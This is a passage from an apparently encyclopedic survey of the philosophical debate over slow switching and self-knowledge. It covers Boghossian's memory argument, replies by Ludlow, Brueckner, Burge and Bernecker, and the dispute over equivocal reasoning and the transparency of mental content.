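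If meanings change this easily, they can change even when people move quickly between groups, which answers one objection to the 1995 argument. But the passenger who asks about books helps decide what "book" will mean for the rest of the flight. Even when people adjust a meaning without discussing it, they are often responding to what the other person has just said. Biff's case is different because nobody has told him, even indirectly, that his neighbors mean something else. *Living Words* therefore gives stronger support to the claim that meanings change often than to the claim that they change without people noticing.

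### The local group, the home group or neither

The argument also assumes that when people move, the usage of their new neighbors starts to determine what they think. Externalists usually explain this influence by semantic deference, as De Brabanter and Leclercq call it in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*. People often use words they only partly understand, intending to use them in the same sense as others in their community. But Biff belongs to two communities that use "chicory" in different senses.

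Butler says that an American who stays in Britain for a long time defers to the people there, especially the experts, and so undergoes slow switching. According to Jackman, Ludlow describes such cases more cautiously. Jackman objects that Biff would let an English greengrocer correct him only because he doesn't know that the two countries use the word differently. If he knew, he could accept that the greengrocer was right about the British word and still think his own American usage had been correct. Jackman concludes that Biff's willingness to accept correction is not enough to change what he is thinking about. Burge's patient doesn't make Biff's mistake, because his doctor belongs to his own community.

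Sociolinguistics offers another way to decide which community counts. Lassiter (2008), in *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, proposes that which community's language people speak depends on whom they identify with socially. On this view, two Americans who live on the same London street and eat the same salads might mean different things by "chicory" if one wants to fit in and the other still thinks of himself as a visitor.

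Deference may also have nothing to do with what Biff means. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that externalists should not require people to defer to experts or to their community in order to share contents with them, a view they call pure externalism. If they are right, we can't find out what Biff means by asking whom he would allow to correct him. An externalist could instead appeal to where he got the word. On Kripke's picture, for example, Biff's "chicory" still refers to the American plant because he learned the word from Americans and never meant to change its referent.

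Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, suggests that which group counts may depend on what Biff is trying to do. Jackman imagines someone talking about Frank, a freckled seven-year-old who has covered his school with graffiti. The speaker says that the principal should call Frank's mother, and that Frank probably gets his freckles from his mother. If Frank is adopted, the first remark is about the woman who is raising him and the second about the woman who gave birth to him, even if the speaker doesn't know these are different women. Jackman explains this by saying that different beliefs about mothers matter more in each context.

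Similarly, when Biff orders "chicory" in a London restaurant, he may mean the British plant, because what matters most is that the waiter understands him. When he phones his sister an hour later about their grandmother's chicory salad, he may mean the American one. If so, the referent would change often and quickly. But the changes would follow Biff's own purposes, so his move to London would not have replaced one concept with another without his knowledge.

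### A changed word or a misunderstood one

Suppose that after ten years in London, Biff points at the British chicory on his plate and says, "This chicory is bitter." If his word has changed its referent, he has said something true about British chicory. If it still refers to the American plant, he has misidentified what he is eating, because he misunderstands the word on the menu. He would say the same words about the same salad in either case, so we can't tell from this remark which has happened.

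Jackman proposes that when someone's beliefs conflict, we should interpret their words so that the beliefs they would keep, if they knew of the conflict, come out true. This suggests a test for Biff, who believes that he ate chicory as a child and that he is eating chicory now. Suppose we show him the two plants and explain that they are different. If he says, "Then I've been wrong to call this chicory," his word probably still refers to the American plant. If he says, "Then what we ate when I was little wasn't really chicory," it probably refers to the British one.

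We have to ask Biff whether his earlier statements were true, not just how he will speak from now on. Jackman points out that a British person who moves to the United States might stop calling cookies "biscuits" so that people understand her, without thinking she was ever wrong to call them that. If Biff, after our explanation, starts using "chicory" as his neighbors do, he may only be adapting in the same way.

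The test has limits. Biff might say that each plant is chicory in its own country. Or he might make up his mind only when we ask, so his answer wouldn't show what he meant the day before. Evidence from before anyone told him about the difference would help. Jackman mentions someone who moves permanently from Britain to the United States without realizing that "robin" refers to a different bird there, and who can't tell the two birds apart. Suppose we had recorded her remarks about robins for thirty years. If she kept insisting that robins stay all winter because they did in Kent, she would seem to be misapplying her old word to the American bird. If most of what she said gradually came to fit the American bird and not the British one, this would be evidence, at least on Evans's theory, that her word had changed its referent.

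A dictionary can show that two groups use a word differently, but not that people move between the groups without noticing, use the word enough in the new group, and would side with that group if they learned of the difference. Ludlow's premise requires all of this to happen often. Gerken (2009), in *Conceptual Equivocation and Epistemic Relevance*, argues that Biff's case doesn't support the general claim that such switches are common enough to matter, at least where people unknowingly reason with two concepts as if they were one. But Gerken thinks the risk of this confusion is extraordinarily high in philosophy. A trip to the greengrocer can show people that they mean different things by "chicory", but philosophers can argue about "pragmatism" for years without any similar check. "Pragmatism" is therefore a more convincing example than "chicory", but a poor guide to how often such switches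 happen to people outside philosophy.

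## Remembering thoughts from before the move

Burge explains how Oscar knows what he is thinking while he is thinking it, but says little about what Oscar knows afterwards. A traveler who has learned about the moves may ask, "Was I thinking yesterday about water or twater?" and have no answer. Burge noticed this problem in 1988, but said only that such questions about memory "require a more complex story".

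Boghossian finds this reply puzzling. As he points out in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, it implies that Oscar knows now what he is thinking, but won't know tomorrow what he was thinking today. Boghossian concludes that Oscar won't know tomorrow because he never knew. If he is right, even self-verifying judgments, the cases Burge's account handles best, are not knowledge.

### The memory argument

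In 1995, Peter Ludlow set out Boghossian's reasoning in a form that later writers have adopted. At t1, before the move, Oscar thinks that water is wet. By t2, he has lived on Twin Earth for many years.

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then he knows at t2 whatever he knew at t1.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. At t2, Oscar doesn't know that he was thinking at t1 that water is wet.
4. Therefore, at t1, Oscar didn't know that he was thinking that water is wet.

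Boghossian calls the idea behind the first premise a platitude. If you knew your neighbor's name on Monday and still remember on Tuesday everything you knew on Monday, then you know the name on Tuesday. So if someone doesn't know something today, they have either forgotten it or never knew it.

The second premise is a stipulation that nothing has damaged Oscar's memory, which is as good as anyone's. Boghossian thinks we should be able to set memory failure aside when we ask how people know their thoughts. He adds that it would be strange if thoughts whose contents depend on the surroundings were easy to know but hard to remember.

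There are two reasons to accept the third premise. Oscar can't make a self-verifying judgment about a past thought. To learn what he was thinking, Boghossian says, Oscar would have to find out where he was at t1 and how long he had been there. Boghossian's story also assumes the replacement view, on which a slow switch removes the old concept. Then Oscar at t2 can't even think that water is wet, let alone know that he once thought so. On the addition view he still has the old concept, but he can't say which liquid he was thinking about.

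Compatibilists have challenged every premise. They disagree about how a slow switch affects a memory, and some of their replies preserve Oscar's knowledge at t1 only by conceding that he loses most of what he could know about his past.

### Knowledge lost without forgetting

People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man driving through the countryside who knows there is a barn nearby. He then enters a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. He may still correctly believe that there is a barn nearby, but he no longer knows it, because he could easily be looking at a fake. In 1997 Anthony Brueckner argued that a slow switch can take away knowledge in a similar way.

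The comparison is inexact because the driver's belief is about his present surroundings and Oscar's is about his past. If fake dimes reach a town on Tuesday, a woman there can still know that the dime she spent on Monday was genuine. She would lose that knowledge only if something made her memory of Monday unreliable. A slow switch may make Oscar's memory unreliable, since he could now attribute a twater thought to his younger self without noticing the mistake. His report of a present thought can't go wrong in this way, because the report contains the thought. Brueckner can therefore say that the twin thought threatens Oscar's memory of his past thoughts but not his knowledge of his present ones.

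In Brueckner's example, which Kraay discusses, someone moves several times and loses the concept of chicory but later regains it. She then says, "I remember that I was thinking at t1 that chicory is bitter," and she is right. Brueckner accepts that she remembers this but denies that she knows it. If nobody has told her about the moves, the possibility that she was thinking of the other plant is a relevant alternative that she can't rule out. If someone has told her, but she doesn't know where she is now, she isn't justified in believing what she says.

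An incompatibilist could stipulate that the traveler meets every condition for knowing something from memory. Brueckner answers that this stipulation contradicts the rest of the story, because the switch prevents her from meeting one of those conditions.

Kraay objects that on this account people can remember their old thoughts only if they are lucky enough to regain the right concept. He also doubts that the account can distinguish a memory from a statement about the past that happens to be true. Brueckner admits that the causal link between the thought and the memory is unusual, because she lost the concept and regained it in between. If the link is too weak, he says, she doesn't remember. Either way, she may have known her thought at t1 and lost that knowledge since. But if Ludlow is right that people often switch without noticing, they must also often lose knowledge of what they used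 to think.

The timing of the move also suggests that Oscar loses knowledge of his earlier thoughts by moving. In the version with a single move, he has spent his whole life on Earth up to t1. If the operative had fallen ill and never come for him, everything about Oscar at t1 would have been the same. So if he didn't know at t1 what he was thinking, either a later event affects what he knew earlier, or he wouldn't have known even if he had never left Earth. Boghossian can avoid this choice by considering only a traveler who has already moved several times. But then his argument about relevant alternatives already applies, and it is unclear what the appeal to memory adds.

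### Memories that take their content from the new place

Ludlow also thinks that Oscar can lose knowledge without forgetting, but for a different reason. He argues that externalists, to be consistent, must say that a memory gets its content from the circumstances in which someone recalls it. On Earth, Oscar stored a thought about water. When he recalls it on Twin Earth, it is a thought about twater. Nothing has gone missing from his brain, but he no longer knows what he knew at t1.

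One argument for this view applies Putnam's thought experiment to memory. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth can be alike on the inside while one remembers drinking water and the other remembers drinking twater. This shows that the contents of memories depend on surroundings, but it doesn't show whether they depend on past or present ones. Each man has always lived in the same place, so his past and present surroundings are the same, and only the memories of someone who has moved between the planets could settle the question.

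Michael Tye defended a similar view in 1998 by appealing to Oscar's remark about water and gin, but Heal showed that the same argument can also support the opposite conclusion.

### Hofmann's objection

Frank Hofmann objected in a 1995 manuscript that Ludlow's view would make true memories false. If Oscar says at t2, "When I was a boy, I thought that water was delicious," then on Ludlow's view he is saying that he once thought twater was delicious. This would be false, because he had never encountered twater as a boy and had no thoughts about it. Before the move, the same words would have expressed a true memory. Hofmann says that memory would become "an empty, absurd faculty", because it could no longer bring back the thoughts people once had.

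Ludlow replied that no memory changes from true to false. If memories with different contents are different memories, Oscar had one memory before the move and has another now. Ludlow also saw no reason to call the new memory less reliable. If someone learns on Earth that water is wet, recalls this before the move, and afterwards recalls that twater is wet, both recollections are true.

Kraay points out that this example concerns a fact about a liquid, whereas the memory argument concerns a person's knowledge of his own thoughts. If we put Oscar's earlier thought into the example, he recalls at t2 that he was thinking at t1 that twater is wet. Twater is wet, but Oscar wasn't thinking about it at t1, so his recollection is false.

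Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is memory for facts, such as that Paris is in France, from episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these correspond roughly to what philosophers have called propositional and recollective memory. The distinction helps to show where Ludlow's reply works, because his example involves semantic memory, while Oscar's memory of what he was thinking on a particular day is episodic.

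On Ludlow's view, even memories of facts are true only where the two liquids are alike. Suppose Oscar had studied chemistry and learned that water contains hydrogen. After the switch, he would remember instead that twater contains hydrogen. This may well be false, in which case just living somewhere else would have replaced a piece of his knowledge with an error.

### What memory is for

Ludlow's deeper answer is that Hofmann has misunderstood what memory does. Ludlow thinks its job is to provide information about past episodes in terms that suit the present environment, rather than to record contents. Sven Bernecker defended this answer in 1998. He granted that preserving a content over time might be enough for memory, but denied that memory requires it.

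Kraay calls this a desperate move. He argues that Oscar's thought at t2 isn't about water in any sense, because it involves a different concept and concerns a different liquid. We would not accept a book about twater as a book about water. He adds that Oscar learns nothing about how his past relates to his present surroundings, because he can't tell the two places apart.

But a memory can be about an event and still get part of it wrong. Someone who remembers her uncle arriving in a red car, when the car was blue, remembers his arrival but is mistaken about the color. Similarly, Oscar's memory of falling into a lake can be about that afternoon on Earth even if he now misidentifies the liquid. This makes Ludlow's position easier to defend than Kraay allows, though Ludlow must still admit that the memory is partly false. It helps him less with the memory argument, which is about what Oscar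 was thinking. When Oscar recalls thinking that twater is wet, he is wrong about the content of his thought, which is what he was supposed to know.

In 1999 Ludlow admitted that such memories are literally false, but he argued that they are useful. A man who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will believe on Twin Earth that they can drown in twater. Because twater is "no less wet or dangerous than water," as Ludlow puts it, this belief may save his life.

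This admission makes Ludlow's position more consistent. Brueckner had found the original version curious, because if Oscar at t2 really remembers what he was thinking at t1, then presumably he knows it, and there is no lost knowledge to explain. Once Ludlow accepts that the memory is false, he can say that Oscar has lost the knowledge because he no longer has the concept it requires. Kraay agrees that this answers Boghossian but objects that Oscar then cannot remember any earlier thought that involved a lost concept.

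Ludlow suggests that the loss is only partial, because the old thought and the new one may play the same role in Oscar's thinking and share a narrow content. Kraay thinks this is just another way of saying that false memories can be useful. A shared narrow content would explain why Oscar still behaves sensibly around lakes, but it would not restore his knowledge of the wide content of his earlier thought, which is what he was supposed to have known at t1.

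### Whether losing a content is forgetting

Brueckner accepts that slow switching removes the old concept, but he draws a simpler conclusion than Ludlow does. At t2, Oscar describes his earlier thought with the wrong concept because he no longer has the right one. Brueckner says that this is a way of forgetting, so Boghossian was not entitled to stipulate that Oscar forgets nothing.

In a note, Brueckner suggests that someone can fail to remember something without having forgotten it. Suppose she has lost a memory, and a friend then tells her what happened. She can now answer questions about it correctly and confidently, but only because of what the friend said. Kraay finds it implausible that she hasn't forgotten, arguing that she remembers again if the friend's account brings the memory back, and otherwise has still forgotten, however well she can repeat the story.

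Kraay, by contrast, treats forgetting as only one kind of memory failure. If a surgeon botches an operation and destroys much of what a patient knew, we wouldn't say that the patient had merely forgotten it. We also tend to blame people for forgetting things, but not for losing a memory through events beyond their control. Oscar's loss seems more like the patient's than like forgetting a birthday, so Kraay concludes that Brueckner's reply fails.

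Much of this dispute is about what "forget" means. In Ludlow's version of the argument, Oscar "forgets nothing", while Boghossian's platitude is about someone who remembers everything he knew. On the replacement view, someone could fit the first description but not the second. If forgetting means the ordinary fading of memories, Oscar may well forget nothing, but he could lose knowledge in some other way, so it isn't a platitude that he keeps it all. If forgetting covers every failure to remember, then someone who forgets nothing does seem to keep what he knew, apart from cases like the fake barns. But then we can't stipulate that Oscar forgets nothing and also say that he has lost the concept he needs to remember his thought.

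So on the replacement view, the argument works only if "forget" changes its meaning halfway through. Boghossian could answer that any loss still needs an explanation, since Oscar seems to recall that day as clearly as ever. Externalists can explain the loss by saying that the switch changed his concepts. If someone doubts that a person can lose a concept without noticing, that is a reason to reject the replacement view, or externalism itself, but the doubt isn't about whether Oscar knew at t1 what he was thinking.

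### Burge's preservative memory

Burge never accepted the replacement view, and he denies that Oscar must lose his knowledge of the earlier thought. In papers of 1993 and 1998, he describes preservative memory, which keeps the content of the earlier thought whatever environment the thinker is in when he recalls it. When Oscar says at t2, "I was thinking that water is wet," and is recalling his thought from t1, "water" expresses his old concept. His statement is true, and if his memory is working properly, he knows this.

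On this view, having a concept is having an ability. Burge writes that "just moving around and acquiring new concepts will not in general obliterate such abilities". Learning Spanish doesn't make someone lose her French. Burge adds that people still have uses for their old concepts, for instance when they talk about their childhoods.

Oscar still can't say whether his thought at t1 was about water or twater. Boghossian takes this to show that he doesn't know what he was thinking. Falvey and Owens would say that he lacks only comparative knowledge, which he didn't have at t1 either, since he couldn't have said then whether his "water" thoughts were the same as those of people on Twin Earth. So Boghossian may be right that Oscar never had this comparative knowledge, but wrong that he never knew what he was thinking.

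Burge's reply depends on Oscar keeping the old concept, but an incompatibilist can insist on a version of the story in which he loses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Burge would then agree with Brueckner that Oscar has forgotten something.

### Can an externalist accept preservative memory?

Ludlow objects that Burge's account conflicts with externalism. Even if some mechanism could preserve a thought's content unchanged over the years, he says, Oscar could no longer have that thought, because his new environment now determines the contents of his thoughts. Kraay replies that this assumes what Ludlow needs to prove, because Burge is an externalist who denies that the present environment determines the content of every thought.

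Externalists agree that Oscar is still thinking about H2O on the first morning after the move, which supports Burge. Past contact with a liquid can therefore let a person think about it when none is nearby. If past contact can do this for a day, externalism alone gives no reason why it couldn't do so for forty years. Ludlow needs a further claim about how such contents fade, and a theory of reference on which only the main source of Oscar's information determines what he refers to would give him one.

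Ludlow's position might be stronger for switches between communities than for switches between planets. An anonymous referee suggested to Kraay that people might keep their old concepts when the liquid changes but lose them when they join a group that uses a word differently. Kraay sees no relevant difference, since in both cases the change comes from long contact with new surroundings. But someone who thinks that what Oscar means depends on whom he defers to could disagree. Oscar may stop letting his old community correct his use of the word, but he will always have drunk H2O as a boy.

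Burge also has to explain how a memory keeps its content, and he says it does so through its causal connections to the earlier thought. Gibbons explains a connection of this kind by comparing thoughts with actions. If you walk around the kitchen looking for water, your walking counts as a search for water because a desire for water caused it, even though the walking doesn't mean or represent water. In the same way, a belief about a thought can inherit its content from the thought that caused it. When a memory and the thought it recalls belong to different environments, Gibbons says we must look at the memory's causal history to see which environment matters.

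But not every causal history preserves a thought's content. Suppose Oscar writes in his diary at t1, "Today I was thinking that water is wet." The operative packs the diary with his other things, and forty years later Oscar reads it. He does not remember that day, but he believes what he reads. His earlier thought caused this belief, and he would not have the belief without it. Yet he may understand the sentence as he would understand a neighbor's, using his twater concept. If so, his present belief does not preserve the earlier thought's content, even though an unbroken causal chain connects the two.

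The brain might store a memory in much the same way. If it keeps something like an inner sentence, which Oscar understands anew each time he recalls it, then Ludlow's account seems natural. Burge needs the stored state to stay connected to the earlier thought, so that Oscar uses the old concept again when he recalls it, without interpreting anything. Burge has shown that externalists may accept preservative memory, but not that Oscar's memory works this way. Showing that would require an account of which kinds of causation pass content on.

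Ludlow also objects that preserved contents would make faulty some reasoning that seems perfectly sound. The next section discusses this objection, which applies to present thoughts as well as memories.

### How Ludlow and Bernecker changed their minds

Ludlow revised his position again in a 1999 book, where he suggested that a single thought might have a series of contents. Oscar's thought at t1 would have a water content while he is on Earth and a twater content once he has settled on Twin Earth. On this view, the memory argument has a hidden premise that a thought's content at t1 is still its content at t2, and Ludlow rejects this premise.

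The proposal would defeat Hofmann's objection. If Oscar's old thought now has a twater content, he is right when he recalls it as a twater thought. But the proposal also implies that moving Oscar to Twin Earth changes what he was thinking before he left. Kraay answers that externalists don't claim this. They hold that the same words can express different contents at different times, but that a thought about water and a thought about twater are different thoughts.

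According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ludlow had come to hold by 2004 that a memory is spread out in time and has stages with different contents. On this view, Oscar's memory of that day can last through the switch. But if its present stage is about twater, having the same memory doesn't help him know what he was thinking at t1. Burge had already argued against a view like this in 1998.

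Bernecker changed his mind more completely. He defended Ludlow's view in 1998, but in 2004 and in his 2010 book he rejected it in favor of one close to Burge's. There he argues that the contents of memories depend on a person's relations to past surroundings. In *Remembering Memory* (2025), he recalls that he came to the subject through Burge, whose account troubled him because it covers only thoughts that people are having at the moment. He wanted to know how people can know their past thoughts, so he spent two years reading psychologists and philosophers on memory.

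His answer separates remembering from knowing. A person who remembers something has a present representation with the right causal connection to a past one, but she need not be justified in what she remembers, or even believe it. The causal process involves storing information, keeping at least a minimal trace of it and retrieving it. The need for a trace might explain what is wrong with Oscar's diary, since the ink is outside Oscar and he keeps no trace of the thought himself. Separating remembering from knowing also lets Bernecker reply directly to Boghossian that Oscar could remember his thought at t1 and still not know that he had it.

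Bernecker also denies that a memory must have exactly the same content as the original thought. It need only be similar, meaning that its content must follow from the content of the original. It doesn't follow from "water is wet" that twater is wet, so Ludlow's shifted memories would presumably fail this test. But it does follow that some liquid is wet. If Oscar lost his water concept, he might still remember thinking that some liquid was wet, which is true but less than he once knew.

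Bernecker holds that no inner feeling reliably marks a representation as a memory. We can remember things that seem unfamiliar and imagine things that seem familiar, so nobody can tell by reflection alone whether they are remembering or only seem to be. This would limit what Oscar can know about his past even if he had never moved.

*A Defense of Presentist Externalism* (de Sá Pereira 2016) defends the view that Bernecker gave up, that the environment at recall determines a memory's content. It argues that only this form of externalism can answer both the memory argument and Boghossian's separate argument about faulty reasoning.

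### Evidence from psychology

All these accounts make claims about how memory works, but most of their defenders reached them without studying it. Burge and Boghossian both tend to treat memory as a store that returns what someone put in. Bernecker criticizes this as the xerox model and mentions an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, published in 1932. Bartlett asked English readers to retell the Native American story "The War of the Ghosts" after various delays. They left out much of what was strange to them and replaced other details with familiar ones, such as changing canoes to boats.

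Psychologists later found that people often remember seeing more of a scene than they saw, and that suggestion can give them memories of events that never happened. If memory routinely rebuilds the past, the stipulation that "Oscar forgets nothing" is stranger than it looked, because nobody has such a memory. These findings also make it harder for Burge to assume that memory normally keeps contents unchanged.

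Bartlett's result is weaker support than it may seem for Ludlow's claim that memory presents the past in terms that suit the present. Bartlett's readers swapped one familiar concept for another and could have seen the difference if he had shown them the story again, whereas Oscar could not discover the change in his concept by rereading anything. A memory that gets many details wrong may also still be about the same thing, as with the uncle and his blue car.

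In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* (*Mind & Language*, published online October 2025), Jay Richardson argues that both Boghossian and his critics have overlooked the science of memory. He sets out parts of a theory of what episodic memories represent and uses them to defend externalism against the memory argument. He thinks this approach promises to replace purely armchair treatments of slow switching and changes how we should see the relation between theories of memory and theories of self-knowledge.

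Concentrating on episodic memory makes sense, because the memory argument is about whether Oscar can recall a particular thought he once had. A theory of what such memories represent could also supply the account Gibbons lacks of which causal links pass on content. Suppose psychologists found that when Oscar recalls swimming in the sea as a boy, his brain fills in the feel of the liquid from last week's bath. The memory would then have causes on both planets. Philosophers would still need a theory of reference to decide whether it was about H2O, XYZ or both.

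## Reasoning with a word that has changed its referent

On Burge's account of memory, Oscar at t2 uses his old concept when he remembers the lakes of his childhood and his new one when he talks about the lake outside his window. He thinks he has only one concept. Boghossian argued in articles from 1992 and 1994 that someone in this position will make elementary logical mistakes that he cannot discover by thinking, however carefully he does it.

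### Pavarotti on Lake Taupo

In Boghossian's example, a traveler remembers that the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti once floated on Lake Taupo, in New Zealand. The traveler has since settled on Twin Earth, where Pavarotti has a double. In de Sá Pereira's retelling (*Dangerous Liaisons*, 2019), "Pavarotti" refers to the man from Earth in the traveler's memory, but to the double in his thoughts about the present. So he may conclude that the double once got wet, although the man he remembers floating on the lake is the Pavarotti from Earth.

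The word "water" causes the same trouble. Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, gives the inference as follows, with the referents added here in brackets:

1. Whoever floats on water (XYZ) gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water (H2O).
3. Therefore, Pavarotti once got wet.

Both premises are true, and so is the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. We can't infer anything about a man who floated on H2O from the fact that XYZ makes people wet. This is a fallacy of equivocation, in which an argument seems to work only because a word changes its meaning partway through.

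One might doubt whether the first premise is only about XYZ, since Oscar's general beliefs about water may rest on experience of both liquids. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, uses an example that avoids this difficulty. The traveler remembers a lake on Earth while he looks at one on Twin Earth, and reasons:

1. There was water (H2O) in that lake.
2. There is water (XYZ) in this lake.
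3. Therefore, there is water in both lakes.

Each premise is about a particular lake, and both are true. The conclusion is false whichever of the two liquids "water" refers to in it.

### Transparency and rational criticism

Oscar can't find this mistake because his thoughts lack what Boghossian calls transparency. A person's thoughts are transparent if she can always tell, by reflection alone, whether two of them have the same content. Compatibilists generally concede that Oscar lacks this comparative knowledge, and Boghossian argues that this concession seriously weakens their position.

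He distinguishes the transparency of difference, which Oscar lacks, from the transparency of sameness. An example of Kripke's shows how the transparency of sameness can fail. Peter hears a pianist called Paderewski and later hears a speech by a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, without realizing they are the same man. Because he thinks no politician could be a great musician, he believes both that Paderewski is a great pianist and that Paderewski is not. On a theory that identifies the meaning of a name with the person it refers to, Peter has contradicted himself, and he can't discover this by reflection.

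Boghossian thinks such cases matter because we distinguish people who lack information from people who handle their information badly, and call only the latter irrational. Suppose someone secretly removes a woman's brain and keeps it alive in a vat, where her experiences continue as before. Most of her beliefs about her surroundings are now false, but she is rational to keep them. She would be irrational if she suddenly started believing that she was in a vat, even though she would be right.

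This distinction seems to require that a rational person can avoid some mistakes just by thinking. Boghossian says that simple contradictions and fallacies have traditionally been treated as mistakes of this kind. Someone who has never studied chemistry can rationally believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not, even though these beliefs can't both be true. But she can't rationally believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that water does not. We expect her to notice that one belief denies exactly what the other affirms, and she can notice this only if she can tell that both contain the same concept. If telling this required knowledge of chemistry, she could miss a contradiction merely because she didn't know any chemistry.

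In *Further thoughts*, Boghossian presents the problem as a paradox made of three claims:

- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflection alone.
- The traveler can't avoid them by reflection alone.
- The traveler is fully rational.

Each of these claims is attractive, but they can't all be true. Externalism seems to support the claim about what the traveler can't do. He also notes that the problem doesn't require space travel, since people could acquire such pairs of concepts by drifting between communities, as in Ludlow's examples.

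### Carrying one content through an argument

Michael Tye denied in 1998 that the traveler equivocates, because he thinks each slow switch replaces the old concept. "Water" then refers to XYZ throughout the argument about the two lakes, so the argument is valid but starts from a false memory. Boghossian finds this implausible, since it seems natural to say that someone who remembers looking out over a lake on Earth is thinking about water. De Sá Pereira defended a similar view of memory in 2016 but had abandoned it by the time he wrote *Dangerous Liaisons*.

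In Burge's reply, Oscar can keep both concepts. Burge argued in 1998 that preservative memory works within a piece of reasoning as well as over the years. Even a short argument takes time, so a person has to hold on to the content of one premise while thinking the next. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer had made a similar proposal in 1992. Faria's *Unsafe reasoning* (2009) explains the idea by comparing the repeated word to a pronoun. In "Laura was confident that she would get the prize", "she" refers to whoever "Laura" refers to. Similarly, if Oscar begins by remembering that Pavarotti floated on water, his next premise amounts to "whoever floats on that stuff gets wet". Both premises are then about H2O, and the argument is valid.

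The argument about the lakes also becomes valid. Oscar remembers H2O in one lake and wrongly judges that the lake in front of him contains the same stuff. He has made a mistake about chemistry, as we would expect of someone who reasons well but doesn't know that he has moved.

However, the result depends on which premise comes first, an objection that Boghossian credits to Jessica Brown. If Oscar starts with the memory of Pavarotti, the argument is about H2O and both premises are true. If he starts with the general premise and uses his twater concept, the argument is about XYZ, and the premise about Pavarotti is false because he never floated on XYZ. Swapping two premises doesn't normally turn a good argument into a bad one. De Sá Pereira infers that these are two different arguments, and that Oscar can't tell which one he is making.

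Laura Schroeter raised a further difficulty in 2007. People often form their premises independently and combine them only later. Oscar might remember the first lake on Monday and look at the second on Tuesday, and have a true belief about each. If he combines these beliefs on Wednesday, there is no obvious reason for either one to supply the content for the whole argument. Burge could say that on Wednesday Oscar forms a new, false belief that the two lakes contain the same stuff. That may well be what happens, but then Oscar's error depends on his taking two liquids to be one, rather than on memory carrying a single content through the argument.

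### Thinking the same thing twice

Ludlow uses a similar example against preservative memory in a 1999 paper, which Kraay quotes. At t2 Oscar falls into some twater and says aloud that he is thinking that water is wet. He remembers also thinking this at t1, and concludes, "I have thought that water is wet at least twice."

If memory preserves the old content, Oscar's first premise reports a thought about XYZ and his second reports a thought about H2O. Both reports are true, but they concern different thoughts, so they don't show that he has had either of them twice. Ludlow thinks this counts against any account of memory that makes such apparently good reasoning bad.

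Kraay replies that externalists can accept that the reasoning is bad, because other arguments also look better than they are. He compares Oscar's reasoning to that of someone who says she can see Hesperus now and saw Phosphorus in the morning, and concludes that she has seen at least two stars that day. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. She has counted one thing twice, whereas Oscar has mistaken two thoughts for one.

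The comparison shows that an argument can seem sound without being sound, which is enough to answer Ludlow. It is less effective against Boghossian. The stargazer has two names, so she can see by reflection that her conclusion depends on the assumption that the names refer to different bodies, and she can ask an astronomer whether they do. Oscar has only one word and sees no assumption to check.

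Burge's account of reasoning could also make Oscar's count correct. Suppose Oscar begins with the memory and keeps its content as he reasons. When he says "I am thinking that water is wet", he is using his old concept. This judgment makes itself true whichever concept it contains, so he is thinking about H2O again and has had the same thought at least twice. Falling into twater may have prompted him to speak, but it doesn't have to determine what he is thinking. As with Pavarotti, though, this defense depends on Oscar starting from the memory.

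### A hidden premise of identity

Some philosophers trace the error to a premise that Oscar leaves unstated. De Sá Pereira attributes versions of this view to Garmendia and Recanati. With the missing premise restored, the argument about Pavarotti becomes:

1. Whoever floats on twater gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. Water is twater.
4. Therefore, Pavarotti once got wet.

This argument is valid, but its third premise is false. So Oscar reasoned correctly from a mistaken assumption about the world, regardless of the order of his premises.

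Robert Stalnaker defends a subtle version of this reply in a book that Boghossian discusses in *The transparency of mental content revisited*. John sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another in a harbor, and he takes them to be parts of a single ship. He points to the bow and says, "This ship is an aircraft carrier." He points to the stern and says, "This ship is British." He concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbor. Stalnaker thinks we should describe John as presupposing that this ship is that one. John needn't have considered the question or stored an answer anywhere in his brain. People usually presuppose something simply by failing to notice that it could be otherwise.

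Boghossian replies that there must be some limit on such presuppositions. Otherwise we could excuse every bad argument by supplying a premise that makes it valid. Stalnaker seems to rely on the fact that John would understand someone who told him that this ship is a carrier and that one isn't. But Oscar has no separate words for the two liquids. If we told him "this stuff is water and not water", he would hear a contradiction. He couldn't understand what he had supposedly been presupposing until we taught him about XYZ, and perhaps some philosophy.

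Being able to learn something isn't the same as presupposing it. Boghossian imagines giving an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without realizing that it depends on the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. A patient teacher might persuade him to accept the conjecture, but this wouldn't show that he had presupposed it all along. He also suspects circular reasoning. If Oscar has the presupposition only because he would rationally accept the correction, we need to know what makes his acceptance rational, and the traditional answer is that he would reach it without simple logical errors.

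In *Further thoughts*, Boghossian adds that Oscar couldn't set out to think that water is twater. Normally, anyone who has two concepts, such as coriander and diamond, can ask whether they apply to the same thing. Oscar can't deliberately ask whether water is twater, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts. If he somehow thought that water is twater, he would take himself to be thinking that water is water.

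Schroeter describes how such cases seem to the thinker. You think that Bush smirks and that Bush swaggers, and conclude that someone does both. You don't consider whether you were thinking of the same man, because, in the words that Boghossian quotes, "your thoughts simply present themselves to you as co-referential". Boghossian uses this remark to show that adding an identity premise would seem absurd to Oscar. Schroeter drew a different lesson in her 2007 article, *The Illusion of Transparency*. She argued that people can be wrong, for empirical reasons, about whether two of their thoughts concern the same thing, even when it seems so obvious that they can't imagine doubting it.

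Boghossian has shown that Oscar doesn't hold the identity premise the way he holds his other premises, but Stalnaker never claimed that Oscar did. Stalnaker regards the premise as part of a theorist's description of Oscar, and thinks the correct description may depend on the describer's purposes. Boghossian answers that purposes are states with contents too. If the contents of Oscar's thoughts depended on a describer's purposes, and the contents of those purposes depended on another describer, it is hard to see what would settle any of these contents.

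### Whether validity was ever open to reflection alone

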